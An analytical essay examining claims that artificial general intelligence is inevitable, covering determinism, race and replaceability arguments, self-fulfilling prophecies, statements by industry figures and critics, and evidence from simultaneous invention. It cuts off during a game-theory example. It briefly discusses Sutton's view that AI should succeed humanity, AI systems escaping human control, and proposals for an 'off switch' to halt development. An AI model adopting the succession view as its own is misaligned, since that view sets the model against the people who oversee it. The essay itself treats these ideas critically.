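# Claims that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and whether they shape research and policy

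## What does it mean to call AGI inevitable, and how could saying so change a decision?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Some company founders, investors and government officials say that someone is certain to build one or both, whatever any particular person, firm or state decides. This kind of account is an inevitability narrative. Such a narrative could be false and still redirect a great deal of money and law, or it could be true and not change any decisions.

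How strong a claim it is to call AGI inevitable depends on how AGI is defined. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses a loose definition, on which AGI matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) describes something much more demanding, a system that learns autonomously, thinks abstractly and has motivation, consciousness and emotions. A person could expect the first kind within a few years and doubt that anyone will ever build the second, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is inevitable may simply be using different definitions.

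### Four claims under one word

People who call AGI inevitable may mean any of four things, and often mean several at once. The first is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. On this view, machine intelligence is possible and knowledge accumulates, so somebody will build AGI. The second is the race narrative, in which companies or states are competing to reach AGI first, and nobody dares stop because the winner gains a lasting advantage. The third is the replaceability argument, in which a contributor reasons that if she does not build AGI someone else will, so she may as well, or even should. The fourth is the destiny narrative, in which building AGI is what humanity, or a nation, is meant to do.

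Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose two princes each pay alchemists to make gold, for fear that the other will have it first. They are in a real race that neither dares to quit, but the alchemists will never make any gold. Determinism can also hold without a race. A single world laboratory with no rival might be certain to reach AGI in a century because the problem is soluble and the staff never give up. A programmer with forty applicants for her job is replaceable even if her government is about to close the laboratory. One of only three firms able to afford the computers may not be replaceable, since its departure could slow the whole field even if the other two compete fiercely.

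Destiny differs most from the other meanings because it is a judgement about what ought to happen, while the others are about what will happen. Someone can expect AGI and dread it. Someone else can think AGI is humanity's purpose and still fear that regulators will prevent it, a fear that makes sense only if AGI is not inevitable.

The claims also entered the debate at different times. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that a technological "singularity", a point at which machine-driven progress transforms human life beyond recognition, was bound to come. His claim was a pure form of determinism, since he was surer that the singularity would arrive than of the technical route to it. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he added an argument from competition, that the advantage would be so large that people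 would do anything to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil added the idea of destiny, a word he used for the singularity in 2001. He extended a pattern of accelerating progress from microchips back to the Big Bang and treated the spread of order as the universe's purpose.

### A disagreement about how technology changes

An engineer's knowledge of present systems does not settle any of these claims. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are really disputes about how technological change works. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics", who do not, and divide each camp into strong and weak groups by how certain its members are. Only strong transformationalists say "inevitable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they place in the weak group, stated two conditions in 2009, that present trends continue and that superintelligence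 turns out to be feasible. He thought both were likely but not guaranteed.

On their account, anyone with a view about AI's future has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it? Over what period does it make sense to forecast technology? Does innovation speed up, hold steady or stall as obstacles multiply?

A long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how hard the last of these is to settle with data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while Modis sees S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. An S-curve has the form L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Well before the midpoint it is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)), so observers at that stage cannot tell which curve they are on. The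 ceiling is also hard to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, though he offered the figure only as a notional one. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States was around 92 per cent and still rising.

Skeptics also have evidence. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That suggests progress will slow unless research effort grows fast enough to compensate. The two camps disagree partly about whether AI can supply the extra effort.

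Expert surveys can also make beliefs about history look like measurements. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and that one of the surveys had a response rate of 31 per cent. They reasonably suspect, but do not demonstrate, that the older singularity thinking entered the forecasts this way.

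They overreach a little in saying that the answers to all three questions are beyond scientific proof, since anyone can check in three years whether a trend has lasted three years. But they are right about the word "inevitable", because it covers every future date and every choice people might make. A chip designer, for example, has no special knowledge of whether two governments could keep a treaty.

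### Four routes from a story to a decision

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that is not true when people first hold it but leads them to act in ways that make it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), a sociology essay mainly about racial prejudice, opens with the example of a sound bank in 1932. After a rumour that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton adds that the prophet will afterwards cite the outcome as proof that he was right from the start.

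*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the concept, notes that Merton's bank is fictitious. The story therefore explains a mechanism without showing how often it operates. Merton did give figures for real banks. Suspensions averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the United States set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, they averaged 28 a year. Insurance gave depositors a reason not to run, so nobody had to argue them out of their fears. The other laws and the economic recovery probably also helped.

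Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. A bank is the opposite extreme, since its survival depends almost wholly on what depositors believe. AGI falls somewhere between. Belief that AGI is coming can bring in money, staff and chips, and so affect when it arrives and who builds it, but belief cannot make a flawed design work. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to think it so. That can be right only if AGI is feasible. Merton also noted the opposite case of the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that provokes the conduct that defeats it. For example, a warning that AGI is coming could in principle lead a legislature to stop it.

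Calling AGI inevitable could also change decisions by feeding fear of a rival. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Merton described a version in which two nations convinced that war is "inevitable" answer each other's moves with stockpiles until the expectation helps to bring on the war. This can happen even if neither side starts with a false belief, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. A race narrative makes the problem worse, because officials who accept it will read a rival's new chip factory as a bid for the lead when it might be industrial policy. The strength of the pressure to race depends on what a winner would actually gain.

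Promises influence decisions less visibly. Suppose a headmaster announces on speech day that the school will have a swimming pool. By spring the treasurer is looking for money, an architect is drawing plans, and a governor who asks whether the school needs a pool sounds like someone trying to go back on a commitment. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), an early work in the sociology of expectations, has as its central claim that promises turn into requirements. A broad promise attracts attention. Funders and engineers translate it into specifications and milestones, judge progress against them, revise the promise and repeat the process. Van Lente followed this process at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations set the agenda and protected the project; the rise of membrane technology; and the worldwide race for high-definition television.

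Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown its practical value and investors must keep funding it. A company raising money to build AGI is in that position. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that such promises help to make a new technology seem necessary. Unlike Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, a promise can change what people do without coming true. Scholars in the Expectations Network, a research group that began in 2002, hold that expectations are decisive for a technology's success or failure, but that early hype often far exceeds the eventual result. Case studies like van Lente's show how expectations influence a technology, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because scholars of expectations are likely to pick cases in which expectations were prominent.

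Finally, calling AGI inevitable can lead people to resign themselves to it. Psychologists have examined in experiments how people tend to come to terms with what they think they cannot avoid. For example, a commuter might campaign against a road toll until the council sets a starting date, then begin to notice that the toll could reduce traffic. According to Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle*, determinism gets much of its power from this sense that a certain future is coming whether people like it or not. The resulting decisions are mostly decisions not to act, such as not filing an objection or not drafting a bill. Resignation is far from universal, however. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, a reply to Bill Gates's predictions about information technology, stresses that many users can refuse the futures others prescribe for them, and gives this as one reason so many forecasts in that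 field never fully came true.

### Telling a cause from a justification

Suppose a chief executive opens a large laboratory and says that if her company does not build AGI, a rival will. She may have decided to build it only because she feared the rival, or she may have already decided to build it for the money and mentioned the rival to justify the decision publicly. She would say the same thing in either case, so we cannot tell from her statement alone whether the rival changed her decision.

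Close observers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar public statements about AGI. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told the US Congress that people in policy circles often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the large companies pursue it in earnest. They also quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some executives of warning about AI to obtain regulation that would shield them from new competitors. Rehak suggests that business motives may help explain why AGI remains a topic at all. He also assumes that narratives affect how people design, use and regulate AI, which needs to be shown in each case.

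The claim that AGI is inevitable counts as having shaped a decision if someone voiced it beforehand, the decision-makers believed it privately as well as saying it publicly, and the decision is hard to explain by profit, curiosity, security or law alone.

The condition about timing excludes reasons that people found afterwards. It also matters for judging sincerity, because people can persuade themselves, a danger Merton called "self-hypnosis through one's own propaganda". An executive who adopts an argument as an excuse may fully believe it five years later, so her sincerity then is little evidence of why she made the original choice. The best evidence of private belief is what people wrote or said in letters, internal emails and minuted meetings when they were not addressing investors, recruits or regulators. Testimony under oath also helps, although a witness has an audience too.

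Claims that AGI is inevitable can influence people who do not believe them. In a bank run, a depositor who knows that the bank is sound still does well to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to panic. Similarly, an investor who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still buy shares because other investors take it seriously. The claims influence him indirectly, through what he sincerely believes about other investors.

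The condition about rival explanations is the hardest to apply, because profit and security are not always separate from the story. A government that responds to a rival's known weapons programme is acting on security, but if it has only heard that such a programme must exist, it is acting on a story about security. Similarly, belief in AGI is needed to explain a data centre that would be profitable only if AGI arrives, but not one that would pay for itself by selling today's services. Often both kinds of motive are present, and the story may have determined the size or date of a project that would have gone ahead in some form anyway.

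This test is strict enough to miss some real influence. When the inevitability claim and the profit motive both favored the same decision, the decision fails the last condition even if the claim caused it, and the claim's influence has to be judged "unproven". Resignation is even harder to detect, because a regulator who never considered a rule leaves no record of why.

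## Who says that AGI is inevitable or humanity's destiny, and who denies it?

Most versions of the claim that AGI is inevitable go back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

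Good wrote that it was more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was certain only about what would follow once it existed. He was also not the first to think of runaway improvement. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of a "singularity", after which machines could improve their own design, according to James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, 2025). O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that people repeated these thought experiments so often that they came to sound like prophecy.

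In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the human brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second. He then extrapolated the fall in computing prices and concluded that a personal computer would match the brain by about 2030. Kurzweil used similar curves in 2005 to put the singularity at 2045. However, these price trends result from the choices of engineers and their customers, and continue only while people keep making those choices.

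### From futurists to company founders

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made versions of the claim for more than a decade. In 2015 he wrote privately to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible. He gave a reason two years later in *The Merge*, a post on his blog, writing that "scientific advancement eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it". He allowed one exception to this technological determinism, writing that "unless we destroy ourselves first, superhuman AI is going to happen". But the laws of physics also allow things that nobody has built, such as a floating bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland.

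In the same post, Altman came close to describing AGI as humanity's destiny. He wrote that people would be the first species "to design our own descendants". They could act as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or they could merge with it, which he thought was the better outcome. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his more recent assurance that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them.

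In 2019 Altman told a New York Times reporter, paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, that technology happens because it is possible. Taken literally, this means a technology only has to be possible to happen, even without a buyer, a government or anyone's decision.

OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) makes a more careful claim, that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders is rising, and superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The claims about cost and the number of builders can be checked, but the claim about the technological path assumes most of what OpenAI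 was trying to prove.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the post, considered superintelligence inevitable. Their claim in the post was weaker. They wrote that stopping superintelligence might require a worldwide surveillance system, which would make it very hard to stop but not necessarily inevitable.

### The two essays of 2024

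In September 2024 Altman published the essay *The Intelligence Age*. A few weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett (2026) closely reads both essays to find what they have in common. His title comes from "sociotechnical imaginary", a scholarly term for a picture of a desirable future that institutions promote until people take it for granted.

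Barkett found the same rhetorical techniques in both essays. Altman and Amodei each reject the role of prophet and then assume it. Amodei, for example, objects to AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts the end of most cancers and a doubled human lifespan. Both men acknowledge risks but don't scale back their forecasts to account for them. Altman answers worries about lost jobs by saying that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Both also make their companies seem necessary while hardly mentioning them. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and the name Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's.

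Altman presents AGI as the next stage of history. He lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, then describes a "path to the Intelligence Age". He sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that the word "path" implies a route that exists before anyone takes it, and that Altman's phrasing hides the people who bet on one research programme and the investors who paid for it. That is a fair reading of the tone, but Altman also wrote that the path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold the last of these.

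The case against Amodei is weaker. Barkett relies on a passage in which Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards the rule of law and democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI offers an opportunity to reach them sooner. This is a hopeful, explicitly hedged theory of political history. It does not commit Amodei to the view that someone is bound to build AGI, so Barkett goes too far when he concludes that both essays present AGI as historically inevitable.

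Barkett argues that the resemblance must come partly from the position both companies occupy, since two competitors with different cultures had reason to sound different. But Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, so the two men had years to pick up the same habits of speech. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness, and he has no comparable company that wrote differently. Two essays in a genre that invites grand visions are not enough evidence to separate these explanations.

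He also considers a more cynical reading, that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly. He calls this "not wrong" but incomplete, because the essays also help to create the role of humanity's authorised steward, which the companies then fill. He would need evidence of how readers responded to show this, and he acknowledges that he has none.

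### A future already written

The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems practise human jobs, hedge much less than most of these writers. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people tend to arrive at it independently. Societies that had no contact, such as those of the Old World and the Americas, developed farming and cities separately. The founders conclude that the economy will be completely automated, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do so.

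This text comes closer to pure determinism than any other here, and it ends with the replaceability argument. Its argument is also convenient for a company that sells automation, though that does not make it false. Its historical examples support a weaker claim than its title makes. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than two thousand years after it appeared in Sumer, so even if a technology is bound to appear eventually, the date can vary by thousands of years.

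### Those who think it ought to happen

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), believes that AI will take over from humanity and that people should welcome it. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he called the succession inevitable and said people should prepare for it and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for expecting it: no single authority speaks for humanity and could settle the matter, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

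The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people do not generally rule their countries. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton argues separately that it is good. He sees it as a great transition in the universe, from things that replicate to things that are designed, and thinks people should be proud to have begun it. He told Patel that this attitude is a choice, which makes him more candid than most people who describe AGI as destiny.

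Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first posted as Beff Jezos. The founders argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself in ways that use up available energy, and that larger and more intelligent civilisations use up more of it. They concluded that people who spread intelligence are going along with the will of the universe. They professed no special loyalty to biological life. Even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature does not create a duty to help it along, since people are right to put out forest fires, which also use up available energy quickly.

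Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) gave related ideas a much wider audience and listed Verdon's pseudonym among its "patron saints". Andreessen described technology as "the glory of human ambition" and the union of markets and invention as a "techno-capital machine". *The Stories We Govern By* (Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, 2025) notes that he also named enemies, including stagnation and regulatory overreach. The manifesto is therefore partly a call to action, and he evidently thinks his side could lose.

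In January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son predicted AGI and came close to calling it destiny. Speaking beside President Trump at the launch of Stargate, a data-centre project, he said AGI was "coming very, very soon" and that this was "the beginning of our golden age".

### Determinism on every side?

Oldenburg and Papyshev wanted to know whether enthusiasts were the only determinists. They chose one text from each of three camps and compared their claims about the future, society, science and human agency. They chose Andreessen's manifesto to represent the accelerationists. For those who fear extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. For critics of AI's present harms, they chose the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

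Oldenburg and Papyshev report determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They conclude that each camp treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. MIRI expects disaster unless governments act together to halt development. Andreessen expects abundance if governments keep out of the way, although he explicitly rejects technological determinism. DAIR, as Oldenburg and Papyshev read it, expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless communities take control of it.

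The resemblance is real, but "determinism" is a misleading name for it. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. MIRI's central argument is that governments can still stop superintelligence, and DAIR insists that people may refuse to build a harmful system even when it is feasible. By the definitions used here, neither holds an inevitability narrative about AGI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also write that Bostrom considers AGI unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with the conditions he attached to his forecast in 2009.

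The study examined only one document per camp, so it cannot show how common any of these views is. It describes itself as a snapshot and acknowledges that it does not establish how such ideas reach policymakers. It also cites Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), who examined government texts on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four countries presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Those texts concerned AI in general, and a minister can expect AI to spread through hospitals and offices without expecting AGI.

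### The deniers

People who reject the claim disagree about which part of it is wrong. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender reject the concept of AGI itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive, and that companies define it to suit their business. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a threshold of $100 billion in profit. A company could reach that threshold by selling enough ordinary subscriptions. The charter's definition is rough, but it describes something engineers could succeed or fail at building, so the term's vagueness doesn't prove that no such system is coming.

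In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, wrote that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability", since if one company does not achieve it another will. It said this excuses governments from dealing with the AI already in use, and called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about the harm data centres do to the climate. He said humans are not set up to coordinate on climate change, so the better bet is to build more computing and let AI solve the problem. Someone who accepts that reasoning can dismiss almost any present harm from building AGI.

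AI Now also cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving field, and it covered only one method, so a researcher could have answered "very unlikely" and still have expected AGI by another route. AI Now itself exaggerates when it says that firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", since its own notes include a forecast of five to ten years by the head of Google DeepMind.

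O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability" around AGI. Since the middle of the last century, he writes, forecasters have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, and the date has kept moving. He thinks this timescale is useful because it is short enough to justify huge investment but too long for anyone to be held accountable for the result. Meanwhile, he argues, money and young researchers move towards AGI, other kinds of AI are left without enough of either, and "the future narrows to match the prediction". He suggests that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us".

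The record of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it does not show that AGI will never come. O'Sullivan is more convincing about the movement of money and staff, which fits what sociologists of expectations have found elsewhere. He is too quick to attribute the claim of inevitability entirely to profit. Profit may explain why executives repeat the claim today, but Good and Moravec had no AGI company to finance. Nor would a profit motive show that the claim is false.

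Wang Peng, a researcher at the large Chinese technology company Tencent, makes a similar complaint in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, which the newsletter writer zilanqian published in translation. Wang argues that once storytellers have set the direction, everyone else can only race faster along it.

Other deniers think that AGI or superintelligence is feasible, and perhaps close, but that people can decide against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They could then use it to impose a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades, while researchers learned how to proceed safely. The paper admits that there may be no consensus on halting, but considers it uncontroversial that humanity "should be able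 to stop AI development" if it decides to. Since that ability would have to be built, these researchers and OpenAI agree that stopping would be a large undertaking, but they disagree about whether it is worth attempting.

By 2026 this view had supporters in the US Congress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Such a bill makes sense only if its sponsors think that superintelligence is possible and that a law could prevent it.

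### Alexandr Wang's two statements

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, attacked the assumption in a long post on X. In early 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he had taken out a newspaper advertisement urging President Trump to win the "AI war". His post followed an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude system, which was unverified when Common Dreams reported it.

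TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang as writing, "Superintelligence is arriving." He thought that models no longer lacked intelligence but still lacked practical know-how and experimentation. Yet he also criticised people in the industry who consider superintelligence inevitable and think that the only task is to make it safe, calling this a "particular form of lazy thinking". He did not want a "handover" of society to AI, and he thought that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to depart from the "default path".

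The two statements look contradictory. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a second post that Wang added the next day. He wrote that other laboratory leaders had already said much of what he had said, and added, "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable." Wang most likely expects very capable systems whatever happens, but thinks people can still choose how far those systems improve themselves and how much control they receive. If so, he rejects the inevitability of one outcome, but his view on whether superintelligence will arrive is close to Altman's.

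His examples fit that reading. He praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and for its part in an industry safety accord. He also endorsed a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. That would suit a company with billions of users, although he may believe in it too. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed with the essay but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it. Fithian thought the obvious alternative to the default path was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate an international agreement with China.

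## Do the arguments that AGI cannot be stopped hold?

People who say that nobody can stop AGI usually rely on one of two arguments. The argument from technology is that once the parts of an invention exist, somebody will put them together. The argument from competition is that even governments that want to stop cannot safely do so while a rival continues.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone within hours of each other. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently proposed natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, mostly at about the same time. They inferred that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not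 depend on any one inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the existence of railways and electric motors made the electric railway inevitable.

Some scholars still hold a strong form of this view. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley writes that almost every significant new technology was invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently.

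Lists of simultaneous inventions, however, leave out the inventions that only one person made, so they can't show how common independent discovery is. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of research on innovation, looks for that rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent. Records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 give a similar figure, 2.9 per cent. The figure for American patents is far lower, at about 0.02 per cent, because the patent office decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million patents.

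If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). So we can't count on someone else to discover most ordinary ideas. But more researchers work on ideas that they expect to matter. The most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10 per cent, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central parts of human knowledge are robust to the loss of any one discoverer, but the minor parts are not.

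Few research ideas have been more widely expected to matter than AGI. Judging by the 148 cases, no single scientist or company is likely to be indispensable to it, which supports the replaceability argument. But this falls far short of showing that nobody can stop AGI. In each case, one inventor could have dropped out and the others would have been free to continue, whereas a law or treaty applies to all of them at once. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray would probably have had the telephone patent, but a law against telephones would have applied to Gray as well.

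AI companies are also much less independent of one another than Newton was of Leibniz. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, writes that the same few people move between the leading companies, which have adopted the same methods in the same order and need hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly. He doubts that something so centralised can be inevitable. He counts only two frontier companies, both in one city, which is too few even by his own account, since he also puts China in the race. But the industry is still concentrated, and that makes AGI easier to stop than the telephone was. This concentration may not last. If OpenAI is right that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, a government that can name every possible builder today may be unable to do so in fifteen years.

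### A sequence without a timetable

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended a careful version of technological determinism. He thought technology advances along one main path, so no society can reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. His evidence included simultaneous invention. He added that inventors rarely make great leaps (nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700) and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

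He argued that this order holds because people can apply only the knowledge they have and build only what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. A useful engine needed large iron cylinders cast with reasonable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

AI fits this pattern well. When Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965, nobody could have trained a modern language model, because neither the chips nor the digitised text existed. But a sequence like this determines only how early people can build something, not when or whether they will. For example, about seventeen centuries passed between Hero's steam engine and Watt's.

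Heilbroner claimed less than many people who now call AGI inevitable. He said his theory gave no timetable. His sequence applied only to societies that want a technology and put effort into it, and he thought rewards and public policy influence where the effort goes. Manufacturers in France, and then in England, tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive.

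Heilbroner also thought that technology seems like an outside force mainly in one period of history, when markets and science have set it loose and the public means of guiding it are still "rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until people built much stronger public control, so a leading defender of determinism believed that politics could end it. Strict determinism has very few defenders. Martin, reviewing a book that reprinted Heilbroner's article, remarked that it is hard to find any historian of technology who holds it.

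Failed technologies help to separate the question of when a technology is widely adopted from that of what form it takes. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) cites the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder as technologies that never fully developed. Water mills became common many centuries later, so ancient societies influenced when the mills spread. Betamax lost to a rival format, but people still watched films at home, so buyers influenced the form home video took.

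Heilbroner quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. The count was meant to show that inventions arrive in orderly groups, but it also shows that a need can be predictable even when the device that meets it is not. The kind of AGI that gets built could matter a great deal, because a system that pursues goals for months without supervision would be much harder to control than one that only answers questions, though both might be able to do most cognitive tasks.

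### Eventually is a long time

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is broader. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This implies that if AGI is possible and research continues, somebody will eventually build it. The conjecture does not specify when or by whom, and because it concerns capabilities, it does not specify the design either.

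The best reason to believe that AGI cannot be stopped is that a ban has to hold every year, and a single successful evasion would defeat it. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year. Its chance of surviving n years is 0.99^n, which is 37 per cent after a century and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. On these numbers AGI is all but certain in the long run, yet the ban has about an even chance of lasting 69 years. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the true one would change over time, perhaps falling as inspectors gained experience or rising as computers became cheaper.

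Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable", as in "10-inevitable", to distinguish the near future from the distant one. He compares the usual reasoning to that of a man who decides that, since he will die someday, he may as well die today. A ban that delayed AGI by 69 years would greatly help people who want time to learn how to control it, even if they were certain that the ban would eventually fail.

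In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for technological determinism, which he called military–economic adaptationism, that does not require technology to have a logic of its own. He argued that people in one place may refuse a technology or reshape it to suit themselves, but that over large regions and long periods, competition favors societies that adopt whatever makes them strong in war and trade, and these tend to displace the others. A duke might keep a ban on cannon for thirty years, but three centuries later most of the surviving states will have cannon. Whether people seem free to choose their technology therefore depends partly on how large a region and how long a period a historian studies.

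This would explain how AGI could arrive even if most people opposed it. But competition favours a technology only when it strengthens whoever adopts it, and an AI system that escaped human control might ruin both its builder and the builder's rivals. Competitive selection is also weaker if competitors can make binding agreements. Dafoe's version of determinism therefore depends on whether the argument from competition holds.

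### Two games with different lessons

In a hypothetical example, two states each choose whether to Race, building AGI as fast as they can, or to Hold, not building it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state. The other state faces the same choices and numbers.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 6 | 0 |
| **Race** | 10 | 3 |

If the rival holds, a state gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding. If the rival races, the state gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

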